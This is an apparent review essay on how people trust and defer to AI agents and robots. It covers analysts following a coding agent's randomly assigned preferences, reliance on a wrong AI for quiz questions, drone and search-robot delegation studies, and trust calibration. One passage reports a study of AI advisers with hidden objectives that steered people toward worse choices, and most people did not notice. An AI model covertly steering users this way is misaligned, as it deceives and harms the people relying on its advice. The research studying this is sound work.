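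But a robot's shape can affect behaviour by changing what people believe about it, as well as in other ways. The researchers think that stress narrows people's judgement and makes them want to stay close to others, which becomes dangerous when they treat an error-prone machine as a well-meaning companion. Seeing the machine as well-meaning is a belief about its goals. An experimenter could ask people to rate the robot's competence and intentions just before the alarm. If people who gave the two robots the same ratings still followed the humanoid more often, its shape would be affecting them other than through those beliefs.

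In another experiment from the same university, over half of participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay, according to UC Merced. A reflex to keep up with a moving leader could not explain their obedience.

### Analysts and an agent with a random preference

People in a fire have little time to think and may know nothing about robots. People usually assume that experts who work with an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether people with relevant expertise also defer. They had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had, each spend about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic.

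The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand it or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the five decisions involved:

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in level | Compare changes over time |
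| Which farms to assess | All members | Only enrolled farms |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Expand | End |

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an experiment in which a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly went against it. Because of the coin flip, analysts who ignored the agent would still have agreed with it about half the time.

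On the four analytical decisions, they agreed with it 86% of the time. To see how much influence that implies, suppose that in a share d of decisions the analyst simply goes along with the agent, and in the rest ignores it and agrees with it half the time by chance. Then

d + (1 − d)/2 = 0.86

which gives d = 0.72. This matches the main effect in the paper: the agent's support for an option made analysts 72 percentage points more likely to choose it. In this simple model, the coin flip settled about seven in ten of the analytical decisions.

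Many analysts also gave up views they had already expressed. When an analyst had taken a side and the agent favoured the other, the analyst switched 60% of the time. The agent's disagreement raised switching by 53 percentage points, which implies that analysts switched only about 7% of the time when it agreed with them. This result probably comes from few cases, because in 77% of decisions the agent had stated its side before the analyst took one.

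The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. Its support for a policy raised the chance that an analyst would recommend it by 17 points, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each analyst made only one recommendation, so there was less data on this than on the analytical decisions. Yet the agent's random preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirming, but it suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion by influencing the steps that lead to it.

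Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. None of them suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences. The explanations are weaker evidence than they seem that the analysts failed to notice the agent's influence, because someone who is asked why they measured yield per hectare will normally give a reason for the measure, and may not think it relevant that a colleague or a machine suggested it.

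The analysts also had good reason to think the agent was competent. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. An analyst who has watched an agent write good code might reasonably take its advice on how to weight farms.

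If both options are defensible, an analyst who follows the agent loses no accuracy and saves the effort of choosing. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Some may not have thought about the choice, while others may have seen that it was close and moved on. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people were persuaded or just went along.

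Neither lower trust in AI nor greater experience, expertise or education reliably reduced the agent's influence on the analysts. This finding does favour the default-reliance view, because if the analysts followed the agent out of trust, those who trusted AI less should have followed it less often. But the trial had only 50 people, most of whom usually followed the agent, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

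Expertise may matter more when one of the answers is wrong, unlike in the farm analysis, where an expert who checked the agent's work would have found no errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 20 professionals use the same AI agent to complete a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, accepting that they would finish less of the test.

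A choice that is reasonable for one analyst can cause problems when many analysts make it. The five decisions allow 32 possible combinations, and an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same one in 91% of runs. Ten teams that consulted the same model could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for ten independent confirmations.

### Giving up "I don't know"

In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants six hard questions about visual details in films, such as what colour the turtle is in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model that nearly always got these questions wrong, which removed one possible reason for following its advice.

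In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. But participants in these two experiments lost nothing by answering wrongly, so by Lee and See's definition they did not need to trust the AI to copy its answer. They may have preferred writing something to leaving a blank.

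The later experiments therefore compared people who answered for no reward with people who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the fourth study, the advice appeared automatically, so people could not choose whether to see it.

| Study | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
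|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%, so many must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

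It also cost them money. If we treat the figures in the table as shares of all six questions, people with AI and money at stake lost about 6 cents a question on average, while those without AI lost about 1 cent. Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and people who took the AI's advice nearly always had a lower chance than that.

But they did not think so. In the second study, Marcoccia and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With money at stake, the average was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. If we read 73.5 as a 73.5% chance of being right, people with AI could expect to earn almost 5 cents for each question they answered. Answering made sense given their confidence, but that confidence was badly mistaken. The people without AI acted against their own estimates, since they answered 79%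 of the questions even though their average confidence was below 50.

These results therefore fit the idea that participants wrongly believed the AI was competent at least as well as the idea that they had no belief about its competence. Participants did not know which model they were using, so they may have relied on their experience of better ones. Marcoccia and colleagues found that several more advanced models often answered most of the film questions correctly, although all of them failed on the hardest one. The experiments also measured confidence in the answer rather than trust in the AI, and participants may have become confident only after choosing an answer.

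People consulted the AI less often when money was at stake, 4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in the second study and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the third. In the fourth study, where they could not avoid the advice, the stake doubled the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, so some people must have overruled the AI. A 10-cent stake is no evidence about whether an AI will get a turtle's colour right, so it should change people's estimate of the AI's competence only if it makes them think harder.

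Some of the original reliance therefore came from a lack of effort, as the default-reliance view predicts. The stake reduced the gap in correct answers between people with and without AI by about a third in Studies 3 and 4, but only about a tenth in Study 2. It did not return the rate of "I don't know" answers to the level seen among people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but they found no sign of this. Larger stakes might have had a larger effect.

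### Habit as a stored judgement

People who follow an agent without thinking may still be acting on an earlier judgement of it. Suppose that checking an agent's answer takes 1 minute and always catches a mistake, and that a mistake costs 10 minutes to fix. If the agent is right with probability r, checking is worthwhile only when

(1 − r) × 10 > 1

or when the agent is wrong more than 10% of the time. Someone who has learned that it is right 95% of the time should stop checking. An observer would then see them accept every answer without a glance, although they are relying on a sound estimate of its competence.

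We can distinguish this from blind habit by changing the situation. If a mistake would waste 100 minutes, the same person should start checking again, because the expected loss of 5 minutes is now longer than a check takes. They should also start checking again if they learn that the agent has become less reliable. The effects of money in the film experiments and of errors during the simulated fire suggest that people do adjust this way, though often not enough.

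Warnings seem to have less effect. In the experiments on identifying enemies, participants controlled a simulated armed drone. UC Merced reports that they let robots sway their judgement even though the researchers had told them that the machines had limited abilities and could be wrong. The robots' advice was random. This nearly tests the default-reliance view directly, but a person who hears that an adviser "could be wrong" may still expect it to be right more often than they are, particularly when the images are hard to read. Telling some participants that the advice was random would be a stricter test, since they would have no reason to follow it.

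People may also fail to weigh an agent's goals because they see no sign that anything is wrong with those goals. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and they multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight.

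In the financial decisions, 97.5% of participants called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% and 78.9% for the two versions with a hidden objective. A few people may have noticed something wrong, but most did not. The experiment shows that people can easily miss a bad goal when the advice sounds reasonable. It doesn't show that they would ignore such a goal if they knew about it, because nobody told them what the adviser was trying to do.

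## Do beliefs about goals change trust once performance is known?

Two studies come fairly close to changing what people believe about an agent's goals while keeping its results the same. One used simulated drones that differed in skill and risk tolerance, and the other used a search robot that learned its partner's priorities.

### Drones that differed in skill and appetite for risk

Xie and colleagues recruited 400 people online to play a game with a simulated drone. In each round the drone could go to one of two locations. The player either let it choose or gave up three points to choose for it. Half the players believed they were working with a robot, and the other half believed another person was choosing the location. In fact, software made the choices for both groups.

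A skilled drone always succeeded in clear weather, and succeeded 83% of the time in rain and 66% in thunderstorms. An unskilled one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. Each drone was also either cautious or risk-taking. It chose the location with the higher expected utility, where the utility of x points is

U(x) = (1 − e^(−αx)) / α

and α is 0.8 for a cautious drone and −0.2 for a risk-taking one. For example, suppose location A offers 4 points in clear weather and location B offers 6 in a thunderstorm. A skilled drone can expect almost the same number of points from each, 4 at A and 3.96 at B. The cautious drone values A at 1.20 and B at 0.82, so it goes to A. The risk-taking drone values them at 6.1 and 7.7, so it goes to B.

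Players first watched the drone search for targets in five rounds and saw the results. They then played three rounds of mapping and three of fire-fighting without seeing any results. After each round they rated the drone's capability, its willingness to take risks and their trust in it.

The players could partly tell the drones apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the capability of skilled drones at 0.52 and of unskilled drones at 0.29. They rated the risk-taking of bold drones at 0.66 and of cautious drones at 0.42. At the end, they chose which of four descriptions fitted their drone, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right.

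| True type of drone | Correct, if told it was a robot | Correct, if told a person was choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, risk-taking | 65% | 75% |
| Skilled, cautious | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Unskilled, risk-taking | 70% | 65% |
| Unskilled, cautious | 52.5% | 25% |

Players often mistook the unskilled, cautious drone for a skilled, cautious one (22.5% of the robot group and 52.5% of the other group). A cautious drone tends to choose good weather, where even an unskilled one usually succeeds, so its caution hid its lack of skill. This is a mild case of the general difficulty of telling competence from goals.

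The mapping and fire-fighting rounds tested whether players held separate beliefs about skill and goals. Mapping and searching both required taking photos in bad weather, but mapping involved a choice between coverage and accuracy instead of a choice about risk. Fire-fighting needed a new skill but involved the same kind of risk as searching. Xie and colleagues measured how much each player's ratings changed between tasks, so a smaller change means a belief carried over more.

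| Change in rating from the search task | To mapping | To fire-fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Intention | 0.22 | 0.16 |

As Xie and colleagues had predicted, beliefs about the drone's skill carried over more to mapping, and beliefs about its intention more to fire-fighting. (They write that intention transferred more to mapping, but their figures show the opposite.) The differences are small, but we would not expect this pattern if players had only one overall impression of the drone.

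### What predicted trust and delegation

Among the 200 people who thought they were working with a robot, the best-fitting equation for reported trust was

trust = 0.21 + 0.42 × capability + 0.18 × intention

A player who rated the drone's capability at 0.8 instead of 0.3 would therefore report 0.21 more trust, and the same difference in intention would add 0.09. But "intention" here means willingness to take risks, so the coefficient of 0.18 shows that players trusted a drone more when it seemed bolder, not that they trusted it more when its goals matched theirs. The statement they rated also described the drone as trying to find more targets, which sounds like praise.

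The analysis of delegation is a better test of goal match because it included the player's own preference. The log-odds that a player let the drone choose were

1.36 + 0.94C − 1.80I − 2.35P + 3.99(P × I) + 2.46R

where C is inferred capability and I is inferred intention. P is 1 if the player preferred the riskier location (or, in mapping, the more accurate map) and 0 otherwise. R is the part of the player's reported trust that capability and intention did not explain. The term P × I lets the effect of the drone's intention depend on what the player wanted.

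The table converts the equation into probabilities for a player who gives the drone a middling capability of 0.5 and whose R is zero.

| | Drone seems cautious (I = 0.2) | Drone seems bold (I = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Player prefers the safer location | 81% | 60% |
| Player prefers the riskier location | 48% | 77% |

Players delegated more to a drone that seemed to share their attitude to risk. The drone's capability mattered less. For a player who prefers the safer location and puts the drone's intention at 0.5, raising its capability from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the chance of delegation from 66% to 77%.

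Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the equation to see how much worse it fitted. They compared the versions using two scores, AIC and BIC, which are higher for models that fit poorly or have more terms. Lower is better, and researchers usually treat a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence for the lower-scoring model.

| Model | AIC above the full model | BIC above the full model |
|---|---|---|
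| Without intention | 83.6 | 66.8 |
| Reported trust only | 82.0 | 59.6 |
| Without capability | 39.3 | 28.1 |
| Without the unexplained part of trust | 37.4 | 31.8 |

Leaving out intention worsened the results the most. However, the gap between the two scores implies that the model without intention had three fewer terms than the full model, so it probably left out the player's own preference too. The poor result for reported trust alone shows that a single rating doesn't capture everything that affects delegation.

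Two features of the game make these results weaker evidence about trust. Players lost three points for taking over, so a player who expected the drone to go where they wanted had no reason to take over, even if they didn't trust it. Taking over also changed only the drone's destination, so it apparently didn't help a player who doubted the drone's skill. This may be why capability had a smaller effect. The study therefore gives good evidence that goal match affects delegation, but not that it affects the trust people report, because the equation for reported trust didn't include the player's preference.

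Comparing the two groups gives more direct evidence about reported trust. Players who thought a person was choosing reported more trust than the robot group and thought the choices were more like their own, but rated the drone's capability about the same. So the groups differed in reported trust and beliefs about goals, but not in beliefs about skill. However, people may trust a person more than a robot for many reasons besides goals, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they delegated.

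### A robot that learns its partner's priorities

Bhat and Shi tested the effect of matching goals by having an intelligent agent adopt its human partner's reward weights. In two experiments, 54 students searched a simulated town for gunmen. Each student completed three missions of 40 sites. At each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and the agent recommended whether to send in an armoured robot for protection. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, and meeting a gunman without it reduced health by 5 points.

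The students worked with a different version of the agent in each mission:

- The non-learner assumed that the student had the same weights as it did.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the student's weights and used them to predict the student's trust and behaviour, but its advice still served its own weights.
- The adaptive learner estimated the student's weights and adopted them.

The two learners used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from a person's choices to the reward weights that would explain them. It has five steps:

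1. The agent starts with a prior, which states how likely it thinks each possible health weight w is. The weight on time is 1 − w.
2. For each w, it calculates the expected reward R of each action. It assumes that someone with those weights would choose action a with a probability proportional to e^(κR). A higher κ means a person who more reliably picks the better action.
3. It predicts how the student will respond to its advice. If t is the student's trust and q is the chance that they would have chosen the recommended action anyway, they accept with probability t + (1 − t)q and refuse with probability (1 − t)(1 − q).
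4. It sees what the student does. It then multiplies its belief in each w by the probability that w gave to that choice, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.
5. It takes the mean of the updated beliefs as its estimate, and repeats the process at the next site.

Suppose an injury and the delay each cost 10, κ is 1, trust is 0.5 and the chance of a threat is 60%. The agent thinks the student's health weight is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8, and recommends going in unprotected. A student deciding alone would go in unprotected 99% of the time with a weight of 0.3, but only 6% of the time with a weight of 0.8. If the student refuses the recommendation, the agent becomes 99% sure that the weight is 0.8. If the student accepts, the agent's belief in 0.8 falls only to 35%, because a cautious student might have accepted out of trust. The agent therefore learns much more from a refusal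 than from an acceptance.

In the experiment with an informed prior, 30 students worked with agents whose starting estimate came from earlier participants in the same task. Those participants had mostly cared more about health than time. In the experiment with an uninformed prior, 24 students worked with agents that began by treating every weight as equally likely.

| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
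|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed prior** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uninformed prior** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
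| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uninformed prior, students trusted the adaptive learner far more and followed its advice more often. Team performance did not differ significantly. With the informed prior, adapting did not increase trust, and students intended to rely on the adaptive learner less than on the non-learner.

Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments made the adaptive learner less predictable, which would fit the certainty view. But this was the only significant difference among seven measures. If the measures were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one significant difference would be about 30%.

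### What the non-adapting agents wanted

The informed and uninformed experiments seem to have differed both in what the learners knew at the start and in the fixed weights that the two non-adapting agents used. Bhat and Shi do not state those weights. But in an earlier report on 12 students, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) say that the non-adapting agents' weights also came from the uniform prior, which has a mean of 0.5. In the informed experiment, the weights presumably came from the informed prior, since Bhat and Shi attribute the lack of any difference to the agents already having almost the right values.

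If so, the non-adapting agents in the informed experiment had roughly the same goals as the students, while those in the uninformed experiment gave health less weight than most students did. A poor goal match then explains the low trust ratings of 0.42 and 0.45 in the uninformed experiment better than a failure to learn. The adaptive learner's 0.65 in that experiment was still a little below the 0.71 to 0.73 for all three agents in the informed one, although the two experiments used different students.

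A weight of 0.5 can lead to very risky advice. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) simulated the task with a penalty of 10 for an injury and 10 for the delay. For an agent with equal weights, waiting for protection always carries a penalty of 5, while going in unprotected carries an expected penalty of 5 times the probability of a threat, which is at most 5. The agent will therefore advise going in unprotected however likely a threat is. In the uninformed experiment, 23 of the 40 sites contained threats. If the penalties were similar there, the non-adapting agents will have advised many students to go unprotected into buildings that probably had a gunman inside.

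### When a mismatch in goals looks like poor performance

This makes it hard to tell whether students reacted to the agents' goals or to their results. In the trust model behind these experiments, advice counts as a success if it earned the student at least as much reward as the alternative would have, measured by the student's own weights.

Suppose two students face the same threats and get the same advice from an agent, which recommends going in unprotected at all 40 sites. Under the simulation's scoring, for a student with a health weight of 0.3, the penalty is 3 for an injury and 7 for the delay, so the advice is right every time. For a student with a health weight of 0.8, the penalties are 8 and 2, so the advice is right only at the 17 sites without a threat (42.5%).

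The cautious student may distrust the agent because it was wrong 23 times or because it has the wrong priorities, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The teams' similar performance doesn't solve this problem, because the agents' advice was not equally good. Bhat and Shi calculated performance from the health and time left at the end of the mission, after the students had made their own decisions. Bhat and colleagues think the drone's reports usually gave students enough information to decide well without the agent. Students followed the non-adapting agents' advice at about 28 sites instead of 36, so they probably overruled a lot of bad advice. Students also found the missions with the adaptive learner less demanding and less frustrating, which could also have raised their trust.

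In the simulation, trust fell only modestly when a cautious human worked with a risk-taking agent and 30% of sites had threats. It fell much further when 70% of sites had threats. Bhat and colleagues conclude that matching goals are necessary for trust only when the risk is high, though this result depends on people judging advice the way the model assumes.

Even a perfect match did not guarantee trust. When the human and the agent were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low, because the simulated human judged the advice by what happened rather than by what was likely. If 30% of sites contain threats and an agent always recommends protection, its advice will turn out to be unnecessary 70% of the time. A real person who cares mostly about safety might be glad of the advice anyway. Because the simulation assumes the trust model, it can't show whether the model is right about people.

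The companion paper also reports a user study, but its figures match those from the 24 students in the uninformed experiment, so it is not a replication. The 12 students in the earlier report may also belong to that group, since the report says that data collection was continuing.

### Agents with the same facts but different values

*More Similar Values, More Trust?* avoids some of these problems because all its agents had the same information. In this 2021 experiment, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman asked 89 people to imagine rescuing a hostage with advice from five chatbot agents. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear and a shield, but they expressed different values. For example, one left the choice of equipment to the participant but said to follow protocol and hand the kidnapper to the police.

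Before the task, participants filled in a questionnaire that ranked ten general values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. One agent promoted a participant's top two values, the next promoted the third and fourth, and so on down to the bottom two. Participants then rated how similar each agent's values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

Contrary to the researchers' intent, participants rated the agents built on their second and third pairs of values as more similar to them than the agent built on their top pair. Mehrotra and colleagues think this happened because a person's general values may not be the ones that matter in a given situation. Someone may care most about independence and equality in life, but want an adviser who cares about security when an armed kidnapper is in the building.

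Mehrotra and colleagues therefore looked at perceived similarity instead. It had a correlation of 0.46 with trust and accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust ratings. More than 72% of participants chose to enter the building with the agent they had ranked highest for both similarity and trust. Of the 55 people who explained their choice, 42% mentioned shared values and 23% mentioned balanced advice.

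Differences in track record can't explain this, because no agent had one. But the experimenters did not control perceived similarity. People may have trusted an agent for its sensible advice and then assumed that it shared their values. The study did not measure how competent each agent seemed, so it cannot rule this out. The analysis of attributes of trust also used 436 ratings from 89 people, and treating several ratings from one person as independent makes a correlation look more certain than it is.

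In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022), participants played with agents in Coins, a social dilemma game in which what is best for one player can hurt the other. After each round, participants could play again with the same agent or play alone. How warm and competent the agent seemed predicted their choice better than its objective performance did. Warmth is close to benevolence, so this suggests that people respond to more than performance. But again the experimenters measured the impressions instead of assigning them.

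### Capability and search strategy

*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) reports a study that might seem to favour the performance view. Eighty people searched a hidden grid for unusual circles alongside an automatic searcher, in 63 trials of 20 seconds each. The searcher reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the circles it had found. It moved back and forth in rows, at random, or straight from one target to the next.

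Dekarske and colleagues found that capability alone largely predicted trust. With each person's ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, average trust was about 0.2 for the least capable searcher, 0.37 for the middle one and 0.55 for the best. But capability accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in individual ratings. When capability changed from trial to trial, a model that included earlier trials predicted trust better than one that did not.

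We can learn little about goals from this study, because its strategies differ only in how the searcher moves. A searcher that wanders at random is looking for the same circles as one that moves in rows. Dekarske and colleagues also left strategy out of their final model because it was collinear with capability, so the model could not separate their effects. Participants saw every capability with every strategy, so the collinearity may have come from how the researchers coded the model rather than from the data. In an earlier analysis, two of the researchers found that people gave higher trust ratings when the search pattern was easier to read.

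### How beliefs about goals and competence affect each other

No direct replication of the drone or search-robot experiments appears to have come out by late 2026. Newer studies show that people use evidence about care or goals to judge competence, and vice versa, which helps explain why the question is hard to answer.

In Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, 80 students searched an outdoor area with a robotic dog for cubes that would help them decode a message. A hidden operator controlled the dog, which found useful cubes for half the students and only one for the others. The dog was also either attentive or inattentive. The attentive dog followed the student, danced when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they did not.

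Afterwards, the dog pointed to answers in nine reasoning puzzles and was wrong on five. Students who had worked with an incompetent but attentive dog followed its wrong answers about as often as those who had worked with a competent one. The two groups also reported similar trust in the dog's ability. Students whose dog was both incompetent and inattentive trusted it much less.

This counts against the claim that confidence in an agent's goals cannot make up for doubts about its competence. But the dog's attentiveness may also have changed what students thought of its competence. One of them said, "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is". Others forgave its mistakes because they made similar ones themselves. The dog was also looking for the same cubes in every condition, so Manor and colleagues varied how much it seemed to care, not what it was trying to achieve. Each condition had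 only about 20 students, too few to show that the dog's attentiveness fully made up for its mistakes.

People can also interpret evidence about goals as evidence about skill. *Intent-Handover* (2025) describes an experiment in which 30 people took objects from a robot. When the robot ignored which part of the object the person would need to hold, people thought it less competent and less reliable, but no less benevolent. They seem to have attributed its failure to consider their purpose to poor understanding rather than a lack of concern.

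The same overlap appears when researchers ask people directly about an agent's values. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a 13-item questionnaire that measures whether an agent seems to understand the user's values and whether its actions reflect them. Among 225 people, scores on these two parts correlated with trust at 0.60 and 0.64. The score for actions correlated even more strongly, at 0.67, with how reliable and competent the agent seemed.

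These beliefs are distinct by the usual statistical test, but they are hard to separate in practice. In one scenario that Hegemann and colleagues used to represent poor value alignment, a travel agent planned a trip to London, Ontario, for someone who wanted to go to London, England, and ignored their request for a cheap trip. Choosing the wrong city looks like incompetence, while ignoring the budget could be incompetence or a different priority. An experimenter who only measures people's beliefs after such an event will struggle to tell which belief affected their trust.

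### An experiment that could separate the views

Changing beliefs about goals directly would be better, and the search robot is well suited to this. It recommends protective gear when the chance of a threat is above 5% if its weights are cautious, or above about 47% if they are hurried, so both sets of weights lead to the same advice at any building where the chance is outside that range.

An experimenter could show everyone the same 40 buildings of this kind, with the same advice and outcomes, and then choose at random which robot's weights to tell each person. The experimenter would not have to lie, because either robot would have produced exactly that record.

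The experimenter should also vary people's own priorities, which could be done by paying half of them mainly for the health they have left and half mainly for the time they have left. Each robot would then match some people's goals and not others'. Without this step, lower trust in the hurried robot might only show that most people dislike hurried robots.

The views make different predictions about what happens next:

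| View | Prediction after people learn the weights |
|---|---|
| Performance | Trust stays the same, because the record has not changed |
| Two-belief | Trust falls when the robot's goals do not match the person's |
| Certainty, in its simplest form | Trust rises equally for both robots, because both are now easier to predict |
| Default reliance | People follow the robot as often as before, whatever they say about trust |

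To test the prediction about certainty, some people would have to learn nothing about the weights.

A supporter of the performance view could still explain a fall in trust by saying that people care about future results as well as past ones. The two robots would give different advice at a building with a 20% chance of a threat, so knowing the weights helps people predict how useful the advice will be. The experimenter should therefore also ask about buildings where the drone has put the chance at 2% or 80%, because the robots would give identical advice there. If people still trusted the mismatched robot less at those buildings, they would be responding to its goals and not just to the results they expected.

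With 400 people, as many as in the drone study, half would have a matching robot and half would not. The study would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust of 0.28 standard deviations. The group that learned nothing about the weights would need participants beyond these 400.

Researchers can also separate beliefs about competence from beliefs about goals by varying why an agent fails. In *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021) proposed a search-and-rescue experiment that compares a performance failure with a moral failure that does equal damage. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022) applies the idea in a three-dimensional simulation instead of a flat grid. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) similarly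 distinguish mistakes from deliberate choices.

In the search task, the robot could send everyone into the same building with a gunman inside. The experimenter would tell half of them that the robot's camera had missed the gunman and the other half that the robot had known the risk and decided to save time. Both groups would also need to hear the same thing about whether the problem could happen again, because a soldier might reasonably forgive a bad camera that an engineer has already replaced.

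## Can trust be matched to what a robot can do and is trying to do?

People often misjudge agents, so designers have tried to match people's trust to what an agent deserves. They have had robots explain their reports, shown people what a robot does at decisive moments, and programmed robots to consider a person's trust when planning. Nearly all of this work concerns what a robot can do rather than what it is trying to do.

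### How researchers score calibration

The simplest way to score how well people's trust in an agent matches its capability is to measure the gap between the two, which Kalluri calls calibration error. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) compares an AI's chance of succeeding at a task with how often people assign it that task.

Raising trust does not necessarily narrow the gap. Suppose a soldier works with two robots, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and thinks each is right 70% of the time.

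| | Trust in the better robot | Trust in the worse robot | Average trust | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 70% | 70% | 70% | 20 points |
| After both robots get a friendlier voice | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20 points |
| After the soldier sees accurate records | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0 points |

The friendlier voice raises average trust by 20 points, but the average gap stays the same because the soldier now overtrusts the worse robot by 40 points. The accurate records close the gap without changing average trust.

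Kalluri found a more extreme mismatch in a computer simulation of human-robot teams. Trust was highest (73.2) in a scenario where the robot was unreliable and only 33.4% of tasks succeeded. Trust was lowest (38.2) in the scenario with the highest productivity. These results depend on the rules Kalluri gave the simulated humans, who forgave failures much more easily than real people seem to. Kalluri cites evidence that people lose about 1.5 times as much trust after a failure as they gain after a success, but the ratio in the simulation was between 0.07 and 0.55. The simulation is a useful warning against judging a team by its trust score, but not evidence of how much people would trust such a robot.

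A small gap can still hide poor judgement about which advice to follow. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, therefore score two rates. Agreement, A, is how often people choose the AI's answer when it is right. Error recovery, R, is how often they reject its answer and choose the correct one when it is wrong. If the AI is right a share r of the time, the person's own share of correct answers is

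rA + (1 − r)R

For example, suppose a search robot reports on 100 buildings and is right about 80 of them, and two soldiers each follow 80 of its reports. The first picks which reports to follow at random, and so follows 64 correct reports and 16 wrong ones. This gives an A of 0.8, an R of 0.2 and 68 correct decisions. The second follows 76 correct reports and 4 wrong ones, which gives an A of 0.95, an R of 0.8 and 92 correct decisions. The first soldier would make 80 correct decisions by following every report.

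The formula counts all correct answers equally, but a soldier who could die after believing one false "safe" report would care more about R than about A.

### A search robot that explains itself

In their 2016 experiment, Wang and colleagues compared the low-ability search robot, which had a faulty camera, with a high-ability one that was always right. Each robot had three versions. One gave only its conclusion, another added how confident it was ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), and the third described what its sensors had picked up. Each of the 140 participants completed three missions with one of the six robot versions, so the groups were small (18 to 31 people).

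| Robot | Explanation | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | Reports followed | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Low ability | Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Low ability | Sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| High ability | None | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| High ability | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
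| High ability | Sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

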